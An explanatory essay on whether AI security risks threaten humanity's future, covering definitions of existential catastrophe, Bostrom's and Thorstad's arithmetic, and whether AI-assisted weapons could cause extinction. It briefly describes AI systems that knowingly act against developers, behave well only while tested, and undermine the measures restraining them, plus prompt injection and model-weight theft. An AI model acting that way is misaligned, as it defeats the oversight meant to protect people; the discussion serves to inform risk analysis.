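# AI Security Risks as an Existential Threat to Future Generations: Arguments and Objections

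## What does it mean to call an AI security risk existential?

An AI security risk is a risk of serious harm from hostile use of AI, attacks on AI systems, AI systems that act against their operators, or conflict over AI. People who call such a risk existential mean that the harm could kill everyone, or leave people alive but permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Either outcome would also be a loss for the generations who would otherwise have come later.

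The best-known version of the claim is a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

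The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* gives no mechanism or probability. The Center kept it short on purpose, writing in the preamble that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". The statement is good evidence of what well-informed people took seriously in 2023, but not of how AI would kill anyone.

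The claim returned to the news in September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher warned of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning. A loss of control could be catastrophic without being irreversible. If people regained control of AI, their descendants might inherit a world that was damaged but not ruined.

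Much of the worry concerns AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all domains. Writers draw the lines differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, plans for systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, found that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December 2026 the strongest models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, though nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

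### The main kinds of AI security risk

A security risk, unlike an ordinary accident, usually involves an opponent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) illustrate the difference in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, to catch random corruption. But an intruder who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum, so the sender needs cryptography and a secret key to guard against intruders. Engineers can estimate how often noise will corrupt a message and allow for it, but an intruder will look for weaknesses they didn't allow for.

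Shah and colleagues use "mistake" to mean a plain accident. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They expect normal engineering practice, such as testing and staged deployment, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or from AI that knowingly works against its developers.

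Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. The system may work perfectly, and making it more capable makes the problem worse. The Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks describes an early case. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer used it to run an agent named ChaosGPT with the aim of "destroying humanity". The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and wrote tweets, but it lacked the ability to carry out that aim.

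Attackers can also target the AI system itself. They can poison its training data, or hide instructions in the text it processes so that it disobeys its operator, a technique called prompt injection. The most consequential theft would be of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Such an attack gives somebody a capability that the developer had tried to withhold, and any catastrophe would usually come later, through misuse, war or a seizure of power.

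Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both a passive route, in which people cede control, and an active one, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. Researchers disagree about whether this is a security problem. Lin and colleagues classify it as a safety problem because no human attacker intends the harm. Shah and colleagues treat a misaligned system, one that knowingly acts against its developer's intent, as an adversary, and they borrow defences that computer security uses against untrusted insiders. The second approach suits the active route better, because a system that behaves well only while testers are watching can defeat a test much as an intruder can defeat a checksum.

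In a seizure of power, a person or small group uses AI to take control of a country or the world. The AI obeys its owner, and other people are harmed as a result. Protecting the model from outside thieves doesn't help if the person planning the takeover already runs the company or government that owns it.

War is fought between adversaries, but it can begin almost by accident. The Center for AI Safety describes "flash wars", in which automated systems behave unexpectedly and rapidly escalate a conflict, much like the 2010 financial flash crash. Shah and colleagues class such harms as structural, meaning that changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented them. Everyone involved in an ordinary accident wants the machine switched off, but rival armies may each have reason to keep theirs running.

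Some of these risks require more advanced AI than others. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a March 2025 workshop that a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. Their scenarios link misuse to AI at roughly its present level, and machine-speed war, global tyranny and uncontrollable AI to superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call only uncontrollable AI "existential". Whether global tyranny is also existential depends on how the term is defined.

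### Global catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophic harm. Human extinction is a far stricter condition. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived.

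An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The U.S. Code uses a narrower one, enacted by Congress in 2022, which limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction. Under that law, a world dictatorship that used AI to make itself unremovable could be a "global catastrophic risk" but not an existential one, however long it lasted.

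Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential if it threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic ...". Bostrom derives this definition from a grid that classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. An AI-written scam that costs one family its savings is personal and endurable. A cyberattack that blacks out a region for a month is local, and endurable for most people there. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. Probability is a separate variable, so a risk can be existential and still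 be very unlikely.

Bostrom then sorts existential risks into four classes, each defined in terms of technological maturity. By this he means a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Class | What happens | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | Attackers use AI to develop and release pathogens that leave no survivors |
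| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | An AI-assisted war destroys industry and no later society rebuilds it |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that wastes most of the possible value, and nobody can put it right | Machines without consciousness replace people and run a rich civilisation that nobody is there to enjoy |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity in good shape and later loses its prospects for ever | A civilisation that has managed its AI safely for centuries loses control of it |

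Bostrom's own example of the unconscious machines shows an oddity in the scheme, where "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life and not the biological species. If an AI system killed every human being and then carried on its own civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would have survived. Strictly, the outcome would be a flawed realization, or might not be an existential catastrophe at all if the machines went on to have lives of great value. Few people who worry about extinction from AI have that reading in mind, and in the ordinary sense of the word the event would be human extinction.

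Permanent stagnation is harder to bring about than it may appear. Bostrom expects survivors of even a complete collapse of civilisation, or their descendants, to rebuild eventually, and says a plausible story of permanent collapse needs "an account of why recovery would not occur". He mostly sets aside subsequent ruination because people alive now can do little about it except avoid the other three classes.

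The word "potential" raises a separate problem. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event can count as an existential catastrophe under one kind of definition but not the other. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and has about a 1% chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and freedom looked secure before the takeover. If potential means the best future still possible, humanity has lost none of it, since the future worth 100 could still happen. Expected value, however, has fallen from 100 to 1.

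On the expected-value approach, an event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

where E is the expected value of the future and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable. Extinction serves as the yardstick, so the definition picks out events nearly as bad as extinction, or worse. With extinction also worth nothing, the regime's takeover uses up 99% of the yardstick and qualifies easily. Greaves concludes that talk of "potential", once somebody has made it precise in a sensible way, amounts to talk of expected value.

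That conclusion loosens the demand for permanence a little, because it is enough to be nearly certain that the damage will last. However, a definition based only on expected value would include cases that few people would call existential. In one of Greaves's examples, a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, even though the torture ends. Since no realistic worry takes that form, Greaves grants that a condition of permanence may be worth adding, and Bostrom's definition already contains one.

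### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the case behind the 2023 statement can run as follows.

1. AI gives some actor (a person, a group, a state or an AI system) the capability to do enormous harm.
2. The defences against that actor fail.
3. The resulting harm is worldwide.
4. The harm is permanent: either nobody survives, or the survivors and their descendants can never recover what they lost.
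5. All later generations therefore lose, along with the people alive at the time.
6. Governments should act now to prevent it.

In security, a threat model describes a path from an actor and a capability, through a failure of defence, to a harm. Chin notes that the term implies a threat actor, which some AI risks lack, and complains that writers on extinction from AI have mostly described it vaguely, without a concrete path from present systems to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence for each step in a path, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. For example, a test in which a model breaks into a company network is evidence about capability, and perhaps about defences, but it does not show whether anybody could use the break-in to cause worldwide harm, let alone permanent harm.

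The step from worldwide to permanent harm carries most of the weight, and a little arithmetic shows why. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of an existential outcome that arrives by way of a catastrophe as

p × (1 − Q)

where p is the probability of an AI-mediated catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and Q is the probability that humanity, once in that catastrophe, still avoids every permanent outcome. Suppose that two analysts agree on a 10% chance of catastrophe. One thinks that humanity would pull through 99 times in 100 and gets an existential risk of 0.1%. The other thinks that the odds of pulling through are even and gets 5%. The figures are invented, but they show how two people can accept the same evidence about dangerous AI and end up a factor of fifty apart.

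AI may not change Q very much for some of these dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) summarized 18 months of work on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, and mainly found that AI alters the speed, scale and interaction of risks that already exist. For an AI-assisted pandemic or nuclear war, then, much of the question about permanence is the same as it was before AI, namely whether enough people would survive and whether they could rebuild.

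Each threat model needs its own argument that the outcome would be existential. Extinction is permanent, so the argument must show how everyone would die, given that people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Someone who predicts a collapse must explain why no later society would rebuild. Someone who predicts a dictatorship or a loss of control must explain why nobody could ever reverse it, and showing that it would last a long time is not enough. Greaves describes a regime that AI has made permanent, where only the inner circle knows this and everyone else keeps hoping for a successful revolt, unable to tell that they have suffered an existential catastrophe. Conversely, people living under a regime that will fall in sixty years may have good reason to think it permanent.

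Some paths to an existential outcome involve no single terrible event, although the numbered list suggests one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes with smaller harms that accumulate until they cross a critical threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise include a separate term for existential outcomes without any prior catastrophe. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer take the decisions back. The worldwide harm and the permanent harm could then arrive together, perhaps without anybody ever noticing an emergency. Anyone who calls such an outcome existential must still show that it would be permanent, which may be harder here because a slow process gives people more time to change their minds.

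The last two steps depend on more than facts about AI. Whether governments should act now depends on how likely the danger is and whether the available measures would reduce it. In the case of extinction, the step from permanent harm to a loss for later generations raises the philosophical question of whether people who never exist can lose anything. This question is easy to overlook because the step seems almost automatic.

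## Why would the loss of future generations make these risks worse?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people would disagree. Judged by the number of deaths, most people would be right. With today's population, the 99% war would kill more than 8 billion people, and killing the survivors as well would add only about 80 million. But those survivors could carry on human history, and nearly all of it may still be to come, since civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

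If Parfit was right, a small chance that an AI-assisted attack kills everyone could matter more than a much larger chance that it kills nearly everyone. This assumes that the survivors recover. If the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people never rebuilt, that war would also be an existential catastrophe, and it would be closer in badness to a war that killed everyone.

### Bostrom's sum and the maxipok rule

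Bostrom put numbers on the comparison. Suppose that a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and that they go on doing so for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that somebody can reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. Then

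10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

and the reduction is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. It would almost certainly make no difference to anybody. Its value comes entirely from the one chance in a hundred million that it saves the whole future.

Bostrom considers 10¹⁶ lives the conservative figure. He estimates that the accessible universe could hold at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life if people settled other star systems, or the equivalent of at least 10⁵² ordinary lives if most future minds ran on computers.

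The calculation depends on moral assumptions that Bostrom states without trying to prove. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, and that two similar lives have twice the value of one. He also assumes that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place, or on whether the person already exists or will exist only if others make certain choices. Most objections to the calculation are objections to one of these assumptions.

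Bostrom draws a rule of thumb from this argument, called maxipok, which is to make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible. An outcome is OK if it involves no existential catastrophe. The rule applies only when people act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. Bostrom says that it is not "a principle of absolute validity", since there are other moral ends. He offers it mainly as an aid to setting priorities, because he thinks altruism is scarce and people shouldn't waste it. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so the worst case is extinction whatever anyone does, and maximin would imply that people should plan for it and enjoy the time they have left. But maxipok cannot rank two OK outcomes, even if people would be far happier in one of them.

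### Reasons that do not depend on counting lives

Someone who distrusts these calculations can still think that extinction would be worse than the deaths it involved. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, lists several reasons for thinking so before criticising the arithmetic. Human projects would never be finished. Every nation, culture and family would end, and so would art, science, music and philosophy.

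The philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses a thought experiment to show how much people already rely on others living after them. In it, you know that you will live a normal lifespan but that everyone else will die thirty days after you do. Much of what you do might then seem pointless, even though your own life would be no shorter. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment that will take fifty years to develop would have little reason to carry on.

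Other reasons appeal to duty. People alive now inherited languages, medicines and institutions from earlier generations, who expected their successors to preserve these things and pass them on. If people owe it to the dead to continue what they began, or to later generations to leave them a world they can live in, then a generation that carelessly lets humanity die out fails in that duty. These duties also apply to preventing a permanent dictatorship, because a regime can destroy what people would have inherited without killing them.

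These reasons give extinction extra weight without making it outweigh everything else. They don't imply that reducing the risk by one in a hundred million is worth something like 10⁸ lives. The end of music would be a very great loss, but it would not obviously be twice as great if humanity would otherwise have lasted twice as long. The reasons also hold even if humanity would have had only a few more centuries.

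### Can people who never exist lose anything?

The oldest objection to counting future lives is that extinction does not harm people who never come into existence. Beckstead sets out the reasoning in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the outline of a philosophy dissertation. If the non-existence of future people does not harm or benefit anyone alive today either, it matters to no one, and so it does not matter. On this view, each future life counts as zero in Bostrom's multiplication, so adding more of them does not increase the total.

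Beckstead replies that the view has implausible implications about having children and about extinction. If a couple know that any child they conceived now would have a short life of constant pain, nearly everyone would say they have a strong reason to wait, even though no child benefits if they do. So the lives of merely possible people seem to count for something. A defender of the objection can answer that expected misery is a reason not to create someone, but expected happiness is not a reason to create them. Many people find this asymmetry natural, but it is hard to explain. Beckstead's appeal to extinction is less likely to persuade, because people who hold the view have usually already accepted that extinction is bad only for those alive at the time.

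The objection is also less useful against fears of permanent tyranny, where later generations do exist and suffer. But a seizure of power would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations the people alive would be different from those who would have lived in freedom. As long as their lives were worth living, none of them could say that the tyranny had made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Many philosophers conclude from it that an act can be wrong without being worse for any particular person, which contradicts the simplest version of the objection.

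A milder position is that new generations still matter, but less so once enough have lived. Beckstead objects that the importance of preventing a catastrophe would then depend on what happened in the distant past. If archaeologists discovered a vast forgotten civilisation, saving ours would become slightly less urgent. People might instead care more about the next few generations because they feel closer to them and expect to share a culture with them. Beckstead allows some of this partiality, but doubts that it fully explains people's concern for the future, since they can take comfort in the thought that intelligent life may exist elsewhere even if life on Earth dies out.

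### Discounting and very small probabilities

Economists commonly discount future benefits by several per cent a year. Part of the discount allows for things like inflation, which don't affect the worth of a life. The controversial part is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. At 3% a year, one life today would outweigh 2.6 million lives in 500 years, and Bostrom's billion years would be worth almost nothing. But it is hard to see why a life should matter less because of when it is lived. Someone in 1526 who reasoned this way would have valued one neighbour's life above the lives of 2.6 million people alive today.

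Discounting for uncertainty is much easier to defend, because nobody may be alive to receive the benefit. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, a benefit in the far future should be discounted by about 0.2% a year for that reason alone. Even a rate this low compounds into a severe discount over thousands of years, and Thorstad's challenge to Bostrom depends on this effect.

The remaining worry is about basing decisions on very small probabilities of vast benefits. In a dissertation, Beckstead first defended the assumptions behind calculations like Bostrom's, then found that in almost any situation they imply people should spend everything they have on pursuing infinitely good outcomes, however unlikely success may be. This implication, which philosophers call fanaticism, is very hard to accept. Beckstead's remedy is a bounded utility function, which limits how good an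 outcome can be, so that beyond some point an extra trillion lives adds very little. This has problems of its own, including a tendency to favour wild gambles when things are already very bad. With this limit, Beckstead thought it "less clear, but still plausible" that reducing existential risk should be the top priority.

Greaves and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, reply instead that the probabilities are not so small. They suggest that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Cyclists wear helmets on a 35-mile ride to guard against a risk of death of about one in a million, and nobody calls them fanatics. The comparison is fair if the estimate is right, but 1 in 100,000 is the philosophers' judgement of a plausible lower bound, not a measurement. It also describes what a society could achieve,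 and someone donating a hundred dollars would have a far smaller chance of averting a catastrophe.

### Thorstad's challenge

The criticisms so far reject some part of Bostrom's moral outlook. Thorstad accepts that outlook for the sake of argument and disputes the mathematics. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the next century is (1 − r), the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of all future centuries, each multiplied by the chance of reaching its end, gives

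value of the future = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. It could in principle last a billion years, but humanity would on average survive only four more centuries. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it. Multiplying the two gives

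value of the reduction = fr × v/r = fv

and r has cancelled out. A more dangerous world offers more risk to remove, but it also has a shorter future to protect, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Reducing a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 0.1v, as is reducing a 2% risk to 1.8%. Even abolishing this century's risk altogether would be worth no more than v.

In this model, with a billion lives per century and a 20% risk in each, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2, or 50 lives, whereas Bostrom calculated a hundred million. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, traces much of the gap to a confusion between the risk in one century and the total risk over all of them. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ gains 10⁻⁸ of Bostrom's future only if humanity then lasts the full billion years. If the risk is constant,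 it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long. That is about a hundred thousand times lower than the 15–20% that many people worried about existential risk estimate for this century.

Thorstad also shows how this affects a practical proposal. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5, on the most favourable of their three models. They assumed that nothing else would wipe humanity out. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $250 to $1,000. By comparison, the best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100.

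Bostrom's calculation also depends on how many people will be born in the future. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most developed countries, and the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears estimate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That projection extends a trend of a few decades over many centuries, so it is a weak guide to what will happen, but it does show that a population large enough for his calculation is an assumption.

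A defender might say that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one. Thorstad also considers this case, letting a century's value grow in proportion to the number of centuries from now (linear growth), its square (quadratic) or its cube (cubic). The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is the same in every century.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
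|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: fv | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear: fv/r | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic: fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth can make the reduction enormously valuable, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. Thorstad mainly criticizes the common practice of combining a very high estimate of risk with an astronomical estimate of the value of reducing it. Under these assumptions, a higher estimate of risk weakens the case for reducing it. Lowering the risk in every century at once doesn't make the value astronomical either. With constant value and a 20% risk per century, a 10% reduction across all future centuries is worth only five-ninths of v.

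Thorstad grants that reducing existential risk may still be quite valuable. If v stands for the lives of some ten billion people, then 0.1v is as valuable as a billion lives, and anyone who could reduce this century's risk from 20% to 18% should clearly do so. But under this model, it no longer follows that tiny reductions outweigh everything else people could do.

### The time of perils

Everything changes if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis says that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. In the simplest case only this century is dangerous, with risk r, and every later century has a much smaller risk, s. Surviving this century is then worth v/s, because the future is as long as the low risk allows, and so

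value of the reduction = fr × v/s = frv/s

With f = 10%, r = 20% and s = 0.01%, the result is 200v. The same reduction was worth only 0.1v under a constant 20% risk, so changing the assumption about later centuries multiplies its value by 2,000. Under the new assumption, a high estimate of present danger strengthens the case for reducing it, as most people expected.

However, the danger has to pass quickly. For the same 10% reduction in a 20% risk, Thorstad's figures fall as the perilous period gets longer, as the table below shows. The one-century column comes from the formula above.

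| Risk per century afterwards | 1 century of peril | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly die before the end of it, whatever anybody does in this one.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea that the risk will fall sharply, hoped that this would happen as humanity grew wiser. Thorstad finds this argument weak, and calculates that even if all nations merged into one, the importance they attach to existential risk would rise at most about twentyfold, far too little to support the argument. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to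 lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people who most fear extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence, which could travel to them too.

*High risk, low reward* gives only a footnote to the argument that matters most for AI, which is that AI itself might end the perilous period. Thorstad says there that it raises too many questions to settle in a paper. The argument is roughly that some dangers, such as nuclear war, could recur in any year for as long as the weapons exist, while others arise only during a transition. If humanity builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the danger of that first step is over, and the new systems could help to detect pandemics, prevent wars and contain other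 AI. On this account, AI causes both the high risk now and the very low risk later.

This is a serious argument, but it fits some threat models better than others. Losing control of the first superintelligence looks like a danger confined to a transition period. AI-assisted weapons and wars between AI-armed states look more like recurring dangers that would continue unless something stopped them. The first superintelligence also would not be the last, and each more capable successor could bring back the danger of losing control unless earlier systems or their human operators guarded against it.

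To hold the risk at 0.01% per century, a protector would have to work almost without fail for thousands of centuries. To be that reliable, it might have to be impossible to remove. If it then had bad aims or served a bad government, the result would be lock-in, which is itself an existential catastrophe. Superintelligence might therefore end the perilous period either by making humanity safe or by permanently ruining its future, and the defenders' argument depends on there being a reasonable chance of the good outcome.

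Thorstad's own verdict has varied a little. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the paper, called the hypothesis "probably false", while the later version says only that it is not well supported. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that neither verdict is enough. Even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Applied to the one-century example, a 1% credence in the time of perils and 99% in constant risk gives

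0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 2.1v

which is some twenty times the value under constant risk alone. The unlikely scenario supplies nearly all of it. To make the two contributions equal, the credence would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies to *Three mistakes* by appealing to much larger numbers. If Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸. Reducing the risk by one part in 10²⁰ would then create an expected 10²⁸ lives, so many that dividing by a hundred, or by a million, to allow for Thorstad's corrections would hardly matter.

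Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) replies that small probabilities need evidence just as large ones do. Anyone can invent a scenario with vast stakes, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, but Thorstad would not give that scenario even a 1% chance. The time of perils hypothesis requires that risk be very high today, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stay low for perhaps a million years. Each further assumption, about population or about how to treat small probabilities, reduces the advantage that vast stakes give the argument. If three independent assumptions each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

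In a comment on that post, Yetter-Chappell objected that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that endless carols are far less credible than the time of perils. Yetter-Chappell's logic is right, since showing that an argument is inconclusive does not make its conclusion negligibly unlikely. But the reply does not settle how much credence the time of perils hypothesis deserves. For AI, that depends on whether aligned superintelligence is achievable and whether it would keep the peace. Because these questions are unsettled, a credence below 1 in 2,000 seems hard to justify. A credence of 1 in 10 would also be defensible, and would make the same reduction worth about 20v.

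### Whose future counts?

The largest numbers in this debate, such as Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, count minds running on computers rather than human beings in the ordinary sense. Bostrom's broad definition of "humanity" can include these minds, since he sees "no reason to suppose" that the biological species is what people have reason to value. In his view, it need not be a disaster if our descendants altered themselves until they were no longer Homo sapiens. But he adds that a successor species might lack the qualities that matter, since intelligence alone is not enough.

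Some people in technology go much further. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reported that Google co-founder Larry Page had dismissed efforts to prevent extinction from AI as "speciesist". It also reported that the computer scientist Richard Sutton had said AI could displace humans and that "we should not resist succession".

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the kinder-sounding version of this idea is the more dangerous one. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) attacks total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems can feel, and get far more happiness than people do from the same electricity, the greatest total would come from giving them everything, even if people died out as a result. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that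 describes a compromise in which such AIs would receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He fears that someone who could not guarantee both human survival and a universe full of happy machines might gamble with human survival.

This is sound as a point about the theory. Simply adding up wellbeing gives humans no special protection, and Bostrom's sum doesn't require the 10⁵² lives to be human. The evidence that anyone at an AI company would act on it is much weaker. Hendrycks points to personal ties between senior staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he discusses would endorse human extinction.

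Utilitarians also have their own reasons to keep humans alive. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything, and a system that had escaped control would pursue whatever aims it had, with no particular tendency to create happy minds. Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. That would protect humans against replacement by machines, but it would presumably also give less weight to people living ten thousand years from now, who are barely connected to anyone alive today.

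Excluding machine minds from the count weakens the case on Bostrom's side too. If only biological humans on Earth matter, the reply to Thorstad must replace its figure of 10⁵² lives with Bostrom's conservative minimum of 10¹⁶, which is 36 orders of magnitude smaller.

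## Could weapons made with AI's help kill everyone?

The value of future generations bears on policy only if something could realistically end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Weapons are the most familiar candidate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), written after the September warnings, lists weapons and loss of control as the two broad paths to catastrophe that experts worry about.

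### More attackers or worse weapons

Few people have ever had the skill to make the most destructive weapons, and most of them had careers, colleagues and little wish to use that skill. If AI can explain and troubleshoot work that used to take years of training, many more people could attempt mass killing, including some who would never have finished the training. To prevent mass killing, defenders would then have to stop every attempt.

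Suppose that each capable person has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, independently of the others. With n such people, the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ

which is about 1% for a thousand people and 63% for a hundred thousand. The figures are invented, and they flatter the argument a little, since they treat a newcomer who leans on a chatbot as being as competent as a trained specialist. They also leave open what counts as a success. An attack that killed a million people would be a success in the attacker's eyes and would come nowhere near ending the species. One success is enough for extinction only if a single attack can kill everyone.

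The risk of extinction depends heavily on whom the AI helps. Helping novices would add attackers, but they would mostly copy existing weapons, whereas experts and governments could use the help to develop new ones. No weapon used so far has come close to killing everyone, so one that could would probably come from experts.

Experts and governments also have more reason to hold back. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a collection of arguments from both sides of the AI risk debate, includes one sceptic's argument that even capable actors avoid biological weapons, because they cannot protect themselves from such weapons and because of international bans. A government at war wants its own people to survive. Terrorists usually want to frighten an audience or force a concession, and they could do neither if everyone were dead. People who want everyone dead, themselves included, are presumably very rare,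 but a larger pool of capable people would contain more of them.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The most detailed public attempt to work out whether AI could cause human extinction is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Their work is therefore also useful for thinking about human attackers, who would face most of the same physical obstacles.

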